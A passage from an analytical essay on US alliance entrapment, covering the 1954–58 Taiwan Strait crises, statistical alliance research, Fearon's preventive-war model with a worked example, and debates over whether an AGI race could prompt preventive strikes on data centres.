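Their finding on entrapment was firmer. Scholars had not identified any war in which the United States fought for an ally or partner that behaved aggressively because an American commitment had emboldened it. This agrees with Tongfi Kim's 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*. Kim argues that entrapment is rare because governments foresee the danger and write their agreements to limit it.

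If Kim is right, entrapment is rare partly because governments work hard to prevent it, so the small number of cases does not show that the danger is small. Prevention also increases the ally's fear of abandonment. Priebe and colleagues report that Washington has used military and economic aid to restrain allies and partners, with both successes and failures.

The narrow definition also leaves out influence subtler than a reckless ally starting a war. An ally can persuade its protector that a local enemy is more dangerous than it is, or take a hard line in a dispute until the protector needs to send more troops. Historians' cases are often uncertain as well. *How to Entrap Your Protector* notes that scholars imply the Ottoman Empire entrapped Britain in the Crimean War of the 1850s, although nobody had tested the claim rigorously. It uses Ottoman sources, including a previously untranslated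 chronicle, to examine the decisions from the supposed entrapper's side. Most studies of entrapment have relied on the protector's archives, which are a poor guide to whether the ally expected to be rescued.

### What the terms of an alliance change

Statistical studies cover far more states than the American case histories and can compare different kinds of promises. Brett Ashley Leeds argues in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression* (2003) that a would-be attacker judges from alliances how likely others are to join the fight, so the effect of an alliance depends on what its members promise. Promises to defend the target make a militarized dispute less likely, while promises to help the challenger attack or to stay neutral make one more likely, because the challenger expects more allies or fewer enemies.

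In an explainer for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, Leeds adds that once an ally is at war, a defence pact makes the United States more likely to join. For the protector, this can outweigh the pact's deterrent effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country without a pact has a 10% chance of being attacked over some period, and an outside power has a 20% chance of coming to its aid. The outside power then has a 2% chance of ending up at war. If a pact cuts the chance of attack to 5% but raises the chance of aid to 80%, the outside power's risk of war rises to 4%, even though the protected country's risk has halved. With an 80% chance of aid, the pact would reduce the outside power's risk only if it cut the chance of attack below 2.5%. A pact can therefore deter attacks, as Leeds's evidence suggests, and still make entanglement more likely, as Lind worries.

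Treaties do not bring allies into wars automatically. Leeds and two colleagues found in 2000 that allies had kept their promises in about three-quarters of the wars between 1816 and 1944 that invoked their alliances. In a 2018 study that extended the count to 2003, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann put the rate at 66% before the Second World War and 22% from 1945. The later figure suggests that governments have usually avoided their commitments. It probably understates how reliable alliances are, however, because attackers tend to avoid countries whose allies they expect to fight, so the wars that do occur disproportionately involve weak alliances.

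All these studies face the same difficulty because governments choose their allies with the risk of war in mind. Threatened countries look for allies, which makes alliances appear to cause conflict, while cautious powers avoid promising help to countries likely to need it, which makes alliances appear to prevent conflict. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances*, tried to correct for this by jointly estimating whether a state forms a relevant defensive alliance and whether a challenger then starts a dispute with it. He found that alliances neither deterred nor provoked aggression.

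Campbell wrote the manuscript as a doctoral candidate, and its result depends on finding a variable that affects conflict only by affecting whether states form alliances. Such variables are hard to find in international politics. The study also measures disputes of every size, so it might miss an effect on the rare large war. Still, the study is a reason for caution about confident claims on both sides. Other researchers were already disputing the deterrence finding, which Leeds and Jesse Johnson had defended together in print.

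Brett Benson, Patrick Bentley and James Ray argued in 2013 that an alliance is most likely to cause trouble when the promise is unconditional and the ally wants to change the status quo, because the ally can share the burden of aggression with its partners. Priebe and colleagues found that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts. The American treaties in the Pacific are conditional in this sense, since they commit the United States to help an ally that is attacked but not one that starts a war.

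Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that emboldenment need not be bad. A country without allies may give in to a stronger neighbour's demand for territory because it cannot win a war, and the neighbour, expecting this, makes the demand. If the country can count on an ally's resources, it will resist, and the neighbour has to decide whether the territory is worth a war. A Taiwanese government that expected American help would be less likely to yield to a Chinese blockade, which might persuade Beijing not to try one. But if Beijing tried one anyway, two governments that refused to yield would be in a confrontation that neither could easily end.

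The risk of emboldenment ought to be greatest when the protector has nuclear weapons. In *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, Narang and Mehta (2019) used crises between 1950 and 2000 to estimate whether a nuclear power's promise of protection made its non-nuclear clients more likely to start or escalate a conflict. In *The Patron's Dilemma*, a talk on a later book she co-wrote, Mehta (2023) argued that the mechanisms that make such protection work also increase the risk of moral hazard. The protector can reduce that risk only by making its commitment less certain.

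Leeds is less worried, and describes the evidence that defence pacts make their members more aggressive as "at best mixed". An ally can refuse to support a partner that makes unreasonable demands, which gives it influence over both sides of a dispute. Her disagreement with Mehta depends on Snyder's old problem of whether an ally can promise help firmly enough to deter an enemy and still credibly threaten to withhold it.

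### Which allies carry the most risk

Averages over many alliances are of limited use to a government managing particular ones. The Carnegie audit, published in October 2025, judged the risk that each of the main Pacific allies would entangle the United States. Chivvis and colleagues rated Australia the least risky, since its quarrels with China have mostly been posturing, and also judged the risk from Japan to be low. They rated South Korea a substantial risk because the alliance could lead to war with North Korea, and by extension with China. They considered the Philippines a risk because of its dispute with Beijing in the South China Sea, and thought it offered fewer benefits in return.

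These ratings are judgements, and some are open to question. The one for Japan seems generous, because China claims the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and which Washington says the 1960 treaty covers. The audit usefully counts burdens short of war, such as a crisis that ties down American forces. Beckley's test for entanglement tends to leave these out.

The ratings measure only the danger to the United States. Okinawa, about 400 miles from Taiwan, hosts half of the American forces stationed in Japan, so an ally that seldom endangers the United States may be in great danger from an American decision. Chivvis and colleagues also excluded Taiwan because the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it, so their ratings omit the dispute most likely to bring the United States and China to war.

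### A partner with no treaty and an opponent with nuclear weapons

The United States has fought for states it had no treaty to defend, including South Korea and, in 1991, Kuwait. It also had no defence treaty with Taiwan when either of the two Taiwan crises on Beckley's list began. *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?* (Armbruster and Friedman, 2022), a paper for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, calls Taiwan a "quasi-ally", meaning a state that Washington arms and supports without promising to defend it.

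Armbruster and Friedman argue that entanglement with a quasi-ally happens in two stages. American officials first link the country to American security through speeches, arms sales and visits. Later, leaders treat that link as a reason to do more, either because the public now thinks of the country as an ally or because leaders fear looking weak if they abandon it. Armbruster and Friedman also think that quasi-allies may overestimate American protection. They suggest this could explain why Taiwan was slow to raise its military spending as a share of its economy after the 1990s.

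Mehta sees uncertainty as the way to keep a client cautious, while Armbruster and Friedman blame it for making clients careless. Both could be true, depending on how the client interprets the uncertainty. An uncertain promise restrains a government that prepares for being left alone, but misleads one that assumes it will get help. The record on treaties with clear terms is therefore a poor guide to strategic ambiguity, whose effect depends on how Taipei, Beijing and Tokyo each interpret it.

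Ukraine is the closest recent parallel to Taiwan. It was a quasi-ally facing a nuclear power, and the United States gave it more than $60 billion in aid in 2022 but ruled out fighting for it, which shows that leaders can back a partner heavily and still refuse to go to war. The same may not be true for Taiwan, because of the Taiwan Relations Act, the American troops stationed nearby and the world's reliance on Taiwanese chips.

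The historical evidence is weakest for wars against nuclear-armed opponents. The United States has never fought an open war with a state that had nuclear weapons; China had none when the two fought in Korea. This is reassuring, but there have been few relevant crises. Suppose there have been ten independent crises that could plausibly have led to such a war. If each had carried a 26% chance of war, there would still have been about a 5% chance of avoiding war in all ten, so ten peaceful outcomes cannot rule out a risk of roughly one in four per crisis. The real risk may be far lower, since nuclear weapons give both sides a strong reason to stop, but the evidence for that comes from theory and the crises themselves, and the statistics on alliances add little.

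Lind identified another route to war over Taiwan. American commentators often argue that the United States must defend Taiwan or lose its credibility with Japan and its other partners in Asia. But when she wrote in 2016, those partners were making clear that they did not want such a war and feared that the United States would someday fight one. The United States could therefore go to war for the sake of allies who would have preferred that it didn't, and then ask to use their bases.

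## How the United States restrained Taipei in the 1950s

In the winter of 1954–55 the United States came close to the kind of war Lind described. Its leaders discussed using nuclear weapons to defend a few small islands on the Chinese coast, largely because they feared that Asian allies would otherwise lose faith in the United States. Most of the allies they consulted wanted the islands given up. The islands were held by the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, who had lost the Chinese civil war, fled to Taiwan in 1949 and meant to return to the mainland. Washington signed a defence treaty with him even though that goal gave him about as strong a motive as a client can have for dragging its protector into a war.

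### A client who wanted the war

Chiang could not retake the mainland with his own forces, and American officials knew that his best chance was a general war between the United States and China. When the Korean War began in June 1950, President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to stop the Communists from invading Taiwan and to stop Chiang from attacking them. In February 1953, President Eisenhower ended the fleet's role in restraining Chiang, a move the press called "unleashing" him. The change alarmed allied governments, and Washington soon began restraining him again. In return for F-84 jets, he promised not to use them against the mainland without American consent.

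Chiang also wanted a treaty like those the United States had signed with Japan and the Philippines. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, put him off, because a pact with a government still fighting a civil war might commit American troops to the Asian mainland. South Korea got its treaty in 1953, but Washington would not ratify it until President Syngman Rhee promised in writing not to restart the Korean War. Chiang saw that he would need to give a similar assurance, and in July 1954 he offered to seek American agreement before any important military action if he could have a treaty too.

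On 3 September 1954 Communist artillery opened fire on Quemoy (now usually called Kinmen), an island a few miles from the mainland and more than 100 miles from Taiwan. Beijing may have been trying to deter Washington from signing a treaty with Taipei. If so, the shelling backfired, because Eisenhower approved treaty negotiations within weeks.

### The treaty and the notes

The two governments signed the treaty on 2 December 1954. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but left out Quemoy, Matsu and the Tachens, the main island groups that Chiang held along the coast. Other American treaties in the Pacific referred to an attack "on" a party's territory, but the drafters deliberately wrote "directed against" in this one. Washington could therefore choose to treat an assault on Quemoy as the start of an assault on Taiwan. The wording was meant to keep Beijing uncertain about the American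 response, and Dulles admitted to Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that this was partly because the Americans were uncertain themselves.

Washington restrained Chiang through a separate exchange of notes between Dulles and George Yeh, the Nationalist foreign minister. Yeh had resisted a public protocol, which would have shown the world that the United States was restraining Taipei. The draft that both sides accepted appears in the State Department's historical documents, in Dulles's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China* (1954). Under it, the use of force from any territory that Chiang controlled "will be a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was clearly self-defence. On paper the rule bound both governments, and Dulles thought this should make Taipei glad to publish it. The notes became public when Eisenhower sent the treaty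 to the Senate the following month.

In *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President* (1954), Dulles told Eisenhower that the terms would "not enable the Chinese Nationalists to involve us in a war with Communist China" and that Chiang would not move military equipment from Taiwan to the offshore islands without American agreement. But the draft covered only forces that the two countries had built up jointly, and it barred moving them only "to a degree which would substantially diminish the defensibility" of Taiwan. Chiang could therefore send many troops to Quemoy and argue that Taiwan was still safe.

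The agreement also left Chiang some freedom to act at sea. His navy had been intercepting ships bound for Communist ports for more than five years, and it was holding the *Tuapse*, a Soviet tanker. According to McConaughy, in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Office of Chinese Affairs* (1954), Dulles thought the circumstances too varied for a blanket rule, but he would expect consultation if an interception seemed likely to provoke retaliation. Wellington Koo, Chiang's ambassador, got him to accept that Washington should speak up when it thought a case needed its consent. So Chiang had to ask before launching an invasion, but it was up to the Americans to object to a seizure at sea.

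### A promise made and withdrawn

The treaty did not end the crisis. On 10 January 1955 Communist aircraft attacked the Tachens, about 200 miles north of Taiwan, and days later troops took the neighbouring Yikiangshan Islands. Eisenhower decided to help Chiang evacuate the Tachens and, to make up for the loss, to announce that the United States would defend Quemoy. The British objected that a public guarantee would encourage Chiang to hold on to the islands, and reminded Dulles that he had said holding Quemoy might require nuclear weapons. Washington dropped the public announcement and told Chiang that its promise to defend Quemoy and Matsu still stood, but that it might disavow the promise if it leaked.

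Eisenhower meanwhile asked Congress for authority to fight. The Formosa Resolution (Formosa was the usual Western name for Taiwan) passed almost unanimously at the end of January. It let him use American forces to defend Taiwan and the Pescadores, including by protecting "related positions" in friendly hands if he judged that necessary. The resolution named none of the coastal islands, so the president could decide whether to defend Quemoy. In February the Seventh Fleet helped evacuate more than 25,000 soldiers and civilians from the Tachens.

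In March Dulles said publicly that nuclear weapons were interchangeable with conventional ones, but by April Eisenhower was looking for a way to avoid war. Hoover, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Hoover) to the Secretary* (1955), noted the danger that the United States would be drawn into a fight for the islands "whether it liked it or not". Eisenhower decided against defending them and sent two men whom Chiang regarded as friends, Walter Robertson of the State Department and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to persuade him to withdraw his forces. In exchange the United States would station a Marine division on Taiwan and blockade part of the Chinese coast. A blockade is an act of war, so the plan might only have replaced one risk of war with another.

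Chiang refused, telling his visitors that soldiers must choose proper places to die and that Quemoy and Matsu were such places. *Chiang Opposes U.S. Policy*, a newspaper report from Taipei that April, reported that he also would not join any talks on Taiwan that included the Communists. The U.S. State Department's *Message From the Secretary of State to the Assistant Secretary of State* (1955) contains Dulles's instructions to Robertson during the visit. Dulles wanted to be sure Chiang understood that the January promise "is now altered", so that Chiang could not later accuse Washington of bad faith. He also asked whether Chiang accepted that the United States would not agree to preventive attacks on the airfields the Communists were building across the strait.

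Chiang had no veto over American policy, but his weakness gave him some leverage, because a protector that fears its client's government will collapse can't push it very hard. Robertson warned Dulles in *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* (1955) that Chiang controlled his cabinet and party less than people thought and that the situation was "highly explosive".

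Beijing ended the crisis. In late April Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, offered to talk directly with the United States, and Washington accepted.

### What the other allies wanted

American officials spent these months worrying about what their allies would think if they let the islands go. In *What Allies Want*, Iain Henry (2020) uses American and Australian archives to examine what the allies did think. He tests three accounts of how a state's conduct in one alliance affects its others. Deterrence theorists expect allies to value loyalty to any ally, so they would predict that deserting Chiang would have frightened Tokyo and Manila. Jonathan Mercer, a sceptic about reputation, argues that allies give a state no credit for loyalty but hold disloyalty against it. Henry argues that allies look for reliability, meaning interests that match their own, and that an ally can be unreliable because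 it is too timid or too aggressive.

| Ally | What it wanted in 1954–55 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Chiang off the coastal islands | Worked on a UN ceasefire plan; Eden called publicly for withdrawal |
| New Zealand | A ceasefire and a purely defensive treaty | Put the ceasefire resolution to the Security Council |
| Australia | No war over the islands | Suggested that it and others might join the Taiwan treaty if Chiang withdrew |
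| Canada | No nuclear attack on China | Told Dulles that Americans would fight alone if they launched one |
| Japan | Peace "at almost any price", in the US embassy's words | Protested privately and publicly, then sought a new security treaty |
| Philippines | A firm defence of the islands | Pressed Washington to hold on, but welcomed talk of a ceasefire |
| South Korea | A wider war, in which it could march north | Urged Washington to treat Quemoy as a symbol |

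Five of the seven wanted Washington to be less loyal to Chiang. Japan was the most exposed, because its 1951 treaty let American forces use their Japanese bases for operations in the Far East without asking Tokyo. The American ambassador reported that most Japanese would see the United States as the warmonger if it fought for Quemoy, and that they might be relieved to see the islands lost. He also warned that nuclear strikes on China could lead Tokyo to ask American forces to leave. After the crisis, Japan pressed for the revision that became the 1960 treaty, partly for domestic reasons and partly to reduce its risk of entrapment.

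Henry admits that Mercer's theory fits South Korea and the Philippines well, and that one crisis cannot establish a general rule. It is also hard to say how far allied pressure changed American policy. The British clearly stopped the public guarantee of Quemoy. But Eisenhower's change of mind in April also followed a survey reporting that subversion on Taiwan was under control, which weakened the argument that losing the islands would bring down Chiang's government. Henry does show that American leaders were badly wrong about what most of their allies wanted, and that it took months of warnings to correct them. He thinks Eisenhower and Dulles would probably have fought if Beijing had tried to seize Quemoy before then.

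Those allies were considering the fate of Quemoy, and they would have reacted differently to the loss of Taiwan. The same ambassador thought Japan would accept a war to defend Taiwan if necessary. Henry still warns that in a new Taiwan crisis that risked nuclear war, some allies might prefer the United States to stay out, and that it could end up fighting with no ally except possibly Japan.

### The second crisis

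Chiang spent the next three years reinforcing the islands he had refused to leave. By 1958 he had about 100,000 soldiers on them, roughly a third of his ground forces. Washington disliked the build-up but did not stop it. On 23 August 1958 Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy again. It fired tens of thousands of rounds on the first day and kept supply ships from landing. The garrison was now so large that its surrender might have crippled the defence of Taiwan. The Formosa Resolution allowed Eisenhower to fight for the islands if Taiwan's defence required it, and Chiang's build-up had largely met that condition.

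From early September, American warships escorted Nationalist supply convoys, but they stopped three miles from Quemoy and left Chiang's boats to finish the run under fire. Mao Zedong ordered his gunners not to shoot at the American ships. The United States also gave Chiang's air force Sidewinder missiles, which helped it win the air battles over the strait.

American commanders had expected that a serious attempt to take the islands would require small nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, according to a history Morton Halperin wrote for the Pentagon in 1966. If those failed, General Nathan Twining, who had succeeded Radford as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw no alternative to strikes as far north as Shanghai. He expected Soviet nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly Okinawa, and thought the United States would have to accept it to hold the islands. The people of Okinawa, then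 under American rule, had no say in this. Eisenhower insisted that any American response begin with conventional weapons and kept the nuclear decision for himself.

Chiang wanted to bomb the batteries and airfields on the mainland. Washington withheld the consent he needed under the 1954 notes, and he did not bomb them, although his soldiers were under fire and he could have claimed self-defence.

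Beijing suspended the shelling on 6 October, and Dulles flew to Taipei later that month. In a joint communiqué on 23 October, Chiang's government declared that its mission of restoring freedom on the mainland would depend mainly on political principles and not on force. Dulles went further on his way home, saying, according to The Harvard Crimson (1958), that the United States was "not going to attack or tolerate attacks against the Chinese Communists" in the strait. The communiqué more or less gave Dulles the renunciation of force he wanted, but it also said that, under present conditions, the defence of Quemoy and Matsu was closely related to the defence of Taiwan, a link Chiang had sought since 1954. Chiang later agreed to withdraw about 15,000 men from Quemoy and kept the rest there. The Communists settled into shelling the islands on alternate days.

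### Did control work?

Victor Cha's *Powerplay* (2009) makes the best-known case that the United States used its alliance with Taipei to restrain it. Cha argues that Washington chose separate bilateral treaties in East Asia, rather than one large alliance as in Europe, partly because it feared that anti-communist dictators such as Chiang and Rhee might start wars to shore up their rule at home. It could not keep its distance from them, because the domino theory held that losing one small country would lead to the loss of others. So it drew them closer through unequal alliances meant to give it as much control as possible over their actions.

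On this view, a firm commitment can reduce the risk of entrapment, which is the reverse of Snyder's dilemma. The commitment came with aid that made the client dependent, and Washington could then increase or reduce that aid. A bilateral treaty suited this better than a multilateral alliance would have. In a 2016 talk, published as Cha and Myers's *Powerplay*, Cha gives the example of Eisenhower holding up a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. Cha concedes that such pressure worked only some of the time.

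The notes fit Cha's argument closely, and so does Chiang's conduct. Even before the notes, in September 1954, he waited four days for American approval before returning fire after the shelling of Quemoy. He never launched the invasion he talked about, and when he pressed for one again in the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration refused to support it. Other evidence fits less well. Dulles at first resisted a treaty because he thought it would increase the danger of war, and he changed his mind only after Chiang offered to accept restraint. In April 1955 Eisenhower was ready to bring other countries into the Taiwan treaty, which is odd if the United States meant to keep it exclusive.

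The garrisons are harder for Cha to explain away. Chiang obeyed the rule against attacking but found another way to increase American risk, by putting so many men on Quemoy that Washington could hardly let it fall. Eisenhower had seen the danger in September 1954, when he told his advisers, "If we get our prestige involved anywhere then we can't get out." His own government had helped to create it by instructing its agencies to encourage and assist the defence of the coastal islands.

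The attempt to restrain Chiang may also have made him more determined. Within three months Washington had promised to defend Quemoy, made the promise secret and then withdrawn it. Henry lists trying to entrap an ally among the ways a state may respond when it fears that ally will desert it, and large garrisons on exposed islands made it harder for Washington to desert Chiang. He also had his own reasons to stay, since leaving would have meant admitting that he would never return to the mainland.

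Restraining Chiang did not end either crisis. Beijing chose when to stop shooting, and Mao came to prefer leaving Chiang in control of the islands, which tied him to the mainland and to the idea of one China. The record suggests that Washington kept Chiang from starting a war with China but could not stop him from making it harder to avoid a war that Beijing might start. Earlier scholars coded these crises as partial cases of entanglement, which seems fair.

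### Which conditions still hold

American control over Taipei in the 1950s depended mainly on aid. The United States supplied most of Chiang's weapons and financed about a third of the investment in Taiwan's economy. Taiwan is now rich and pays for its own arms, but Washington keeps some influence because Taiwan still depends on American weapons, spare parts and intelligence and has no other protector. That influence is harder to use now. A serious threat to cut off arms would go against the Taiwan Relations Act and endanger America's own supply of AI chips, whereas in 1954 the American economy needed nothing from Taiwan that it could not get elsewhere.

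The written veto lapsed with the treaty, and the Taiwan Relations Act did not replace it. Washington now has to rely on persuasion and public criticism. In December 2003, with the Chinese premier beside him, President George W. Bush criticised Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, for seeming ready to change the status quo on his own. Chen still held his referendum on relations with China the following March, though with milder questions. Some American scholars want to make help depend on Taipei's conduct again, but even if one elected government accepted such a condition, its successor might reject it.

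Taiwan is even less able to attack China alone than it was in Chiang's day, and since 1991 its governments have not claimed a right to retake the mainland by force. It has missiles that can reach Chinese territory, but it would have little reason to fire them except in reply to an attack, which even the 1954 notes would have allowed. Taiwan's inability to attack alone is the condition that has held up best, but it is now the least important. Chiang needed American ships and aircraft to attack the mainland, which was what Washington feared most. A Taiwanese president could declare formal independence without them, and China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 treats Taiwan's secession as grounds for using force.

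## Preventive war and AI-driven shifts in power

In 1955 Washington ruled out attacks by Chiang Kai-shek on unfinished Communist airfields. The attacks would have been preventive, because he would have struck then to avoid being weaker later. Some writers on AI fear that the United States or China could attack the other's data centres for the same reason. If one government expects the other's AI to bring a large and lasting advantage, it may prefer a war now to the peace it would have to accept later.

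### A promise that nobody can enforce

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always some division of a disputed good that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a bargain because they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or because they cannot commit themselves to keep it. He attributes preventive war to this inability to commit.

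Suppose two states dispute some territory and one is growing stronger relative to the other. They could agree on a division that reflects the present balance of power. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state will give way rather than fight a war it is now more likely to lose. The rising state may sincerely promise not to demand more, but no court or police force can enforce the promise. The declining state knows this and may attack while its chances are still good.

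Preventive war can happen even if the two governments judge each other correctly and neither is especially greedy. The declining state worries about the peace it will have to accept later, and it need not fear invasion. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over an economy that relied on oil.

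German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concluded that the fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

In his model, the stake is worth 1 in each period, for ever. In every period the riser demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. The declining state attacks at once if

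δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where

- p₁ is the riser's chance of winning a war now
- p₂ is its chance of winning from the next period onwards
- c is the cost of war to the declining state, in the same units as the stake
- δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received next period.

This follows from comparing the declining state's payoffs from fighting now and from accepting the riser's best offer. Fighting now is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. The riser's best offer is the whole stake in this period, after which it will leave the declining state only just enough to prevent a war. Accepting this offer is worth 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]. If fighting is worth more, no available offer can prevent war.

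The condition holds only while the term in square brackets is positive, meaning that the declining state could still gain from fighting later. If its losses from war would exceed the share it could win, it will give up everything next period without a fight, and zero must replace the bracketed term.

### A worked case

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war grows from 0.4 to 0.7, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The whole stake, over all periods, is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. For the declining state, fighting now is worth 6 − c, where c is its loss from war. The best peace is worth 1 plus 0.9 times the larger of 0 and 3 − c.

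| Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Declining state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 8 | −2 | 1 | Accept peace |
| 50 | −44 | 1 | Accept peace |

An attack is worthwhile only if c is below 5, half the value of the stake. Putting these numbers straight into the condition gives 23, which is wrong because the condition stops applying once c passes 3. The top row shows how wasteful war is. If each side loses 2 by fighting, the declining state ends up with 4 and the rising state with 2, while a permanent even split would give them 5 each. They can't have the even split because the rising state would demand nine-tenths in the next period.

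Nuclear weapons put most wars between great powers in the bottom row. A government might still hope to keep an attack limited. Suppose it would lose 2 units in a conventional war and a further 100 in a nuclear exchange. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the government puts the chance of a nuclear exchange below 3%.

That figure assumes that peace can lead to nothing worse than losing the stake. If leaders thought that a rival's AI would also end their state's independence, and counted this as a further loss of 10, the best peace would be worth −8 and they would accept a nuclear risk of up to 12%. If defeat in a war now would bring the same loss, the limit would be 8%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk leaders would accept depends on whether they think AI threatens their state's survival or only its bargaining position.

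The model probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the rising state makes all the demands and its own losses in a war never restrain it. A rising state facing a nuclear-armed opponent would have reason to ask for less than everything.

### When an attack might look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They ask what leaders would have to believe before attacking and group the answers under four variables.

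The size, speed and duration of an expected shift in power all affect the risk of preventive war. According to passages quoted in the newsletter Import AI, leaders would be most tempted to attack if they thought AGI would make a rival's economy grow enormously and give it an overwhelming edge in war. The temptation would be stronger still if they thought this would happen quickly and that latecomers could not catch up. Speed matters in Fearon's model too. If the rising state's chance of winning went only from 0.40 to 0.44 and stayed there, his condition for a preventive attack would not be met, however small the attacker's losses. Powell (2006) later argued that a large, rapid shift in power underlies both preventive war and the other commitment problems Fearon described.

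**The effectiveness of an attack.** Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but engineers can copy a trained model to another site in advance, and the knowledge of how to train it survives. The attacker may gain only a delay. A year's delay might matter a great deal to a government that expected to catch up in that time, but little to one that was falling further behind.

**The cost of an attack.** This includes retaliation, lost trade and the reaction of other states, as well as the risk of nuclear war.

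A government has less to lose by fighting early if it expects to fight its rival eventually, or expects excessive demands once the rival is stronger. A believable promise of restraint from the rival would make waiting safer, but the rival may be unable to make one, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The two countries leading in AI have nuclear weapons, and either would have to start a war over research that looks harmless from outside. To think this worthwhile, leaders would have to be confident that AGI is close, that it will be decisive, that an attack can stop it, and that the war will stay limited.

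They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A government that has AGI knows what the monopoly is worth and may have better weapons to defend it, while a government trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast, against a rival that may already be stronger.

If the United States reached AGI first, Washington would have the stronger motive for a preventive strike, and China could retaliate against the allies that host American forces. That prospect is uncomfortable for allied governments, which usually worry about China attacking first. At least one American analyst has proposed that Washington consider striking Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching AGI first. If such strikes led to a war that drew in an ally, that would be a clear case of entrapment.

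Import AI's discussion of the RAND work describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. The more they persuade leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, the more tempting a preventive attack becomes. But keeping leaders ignorant would leave them to face the shift unprepared and under pressure.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Concern about preventive war depends on AI changing more than the economy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of advantage that might follow from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. At the lower level, a state could subdue its opponents with cyber weapons or drones while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. At the higher level, it could escape nuclear retaliation, for example by tracking every missile submarine and mobile launcher or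 by building an impenetrable missile defence. They call this a "strategic monopoly" and think that merely pursuing one could tempt rivals to act before they lose the chance. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Fearon doubts that AI will bring about the higher level. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that a disarming first strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. A perfect defence would face the same difficulties. So even a state with huge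 economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

If Fearon is right, China doesn't need to fight for its survival merely because America has better AI. But his 1995 article explains that a declining state also fights to avoid a worse peace, not only to avoid conquest. A state with secure nuclear weapons could still lose influence, markets or a territorial claim to a rival with better AI. These stakes would be smaller than survival, though, and in the worked case even a 3% chance of nuclear war was then too high to justify an attack. Together, Fearon's two arguments suggest that a deliberate attack is unlikely, but that a government could still take limited actions whose risks it underestimates.

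Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the technical facts. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is impossible. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and suggests that faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the opposite, arguing that haste already leads companies and states to neglect safety.

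In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung weigh the same evidence as Burdette and Demelash but are less reassured. They grant that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and that war against a nuclear power over AI research is hard to imagine. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves in a rapid cycle, which they call an intelligence explosion. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

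Some of their reasons for reassurance will last longer than others. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons will deter in the future much as they do now. But leaders' disbelief could disappear within months if AI systems gave them a striking demonstration. AI is also harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could each believe they were likely to win. Such hidden information is Fearon's other explanation for war, and it can add to the commitment problem.

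### Threatening sabotage or preparing to endure

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, no state would bid for AI dominance because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals might start by covertly degrading a training run and go as far as attacking data centres. The three think this situation already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments tell each other which steps would bring which response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

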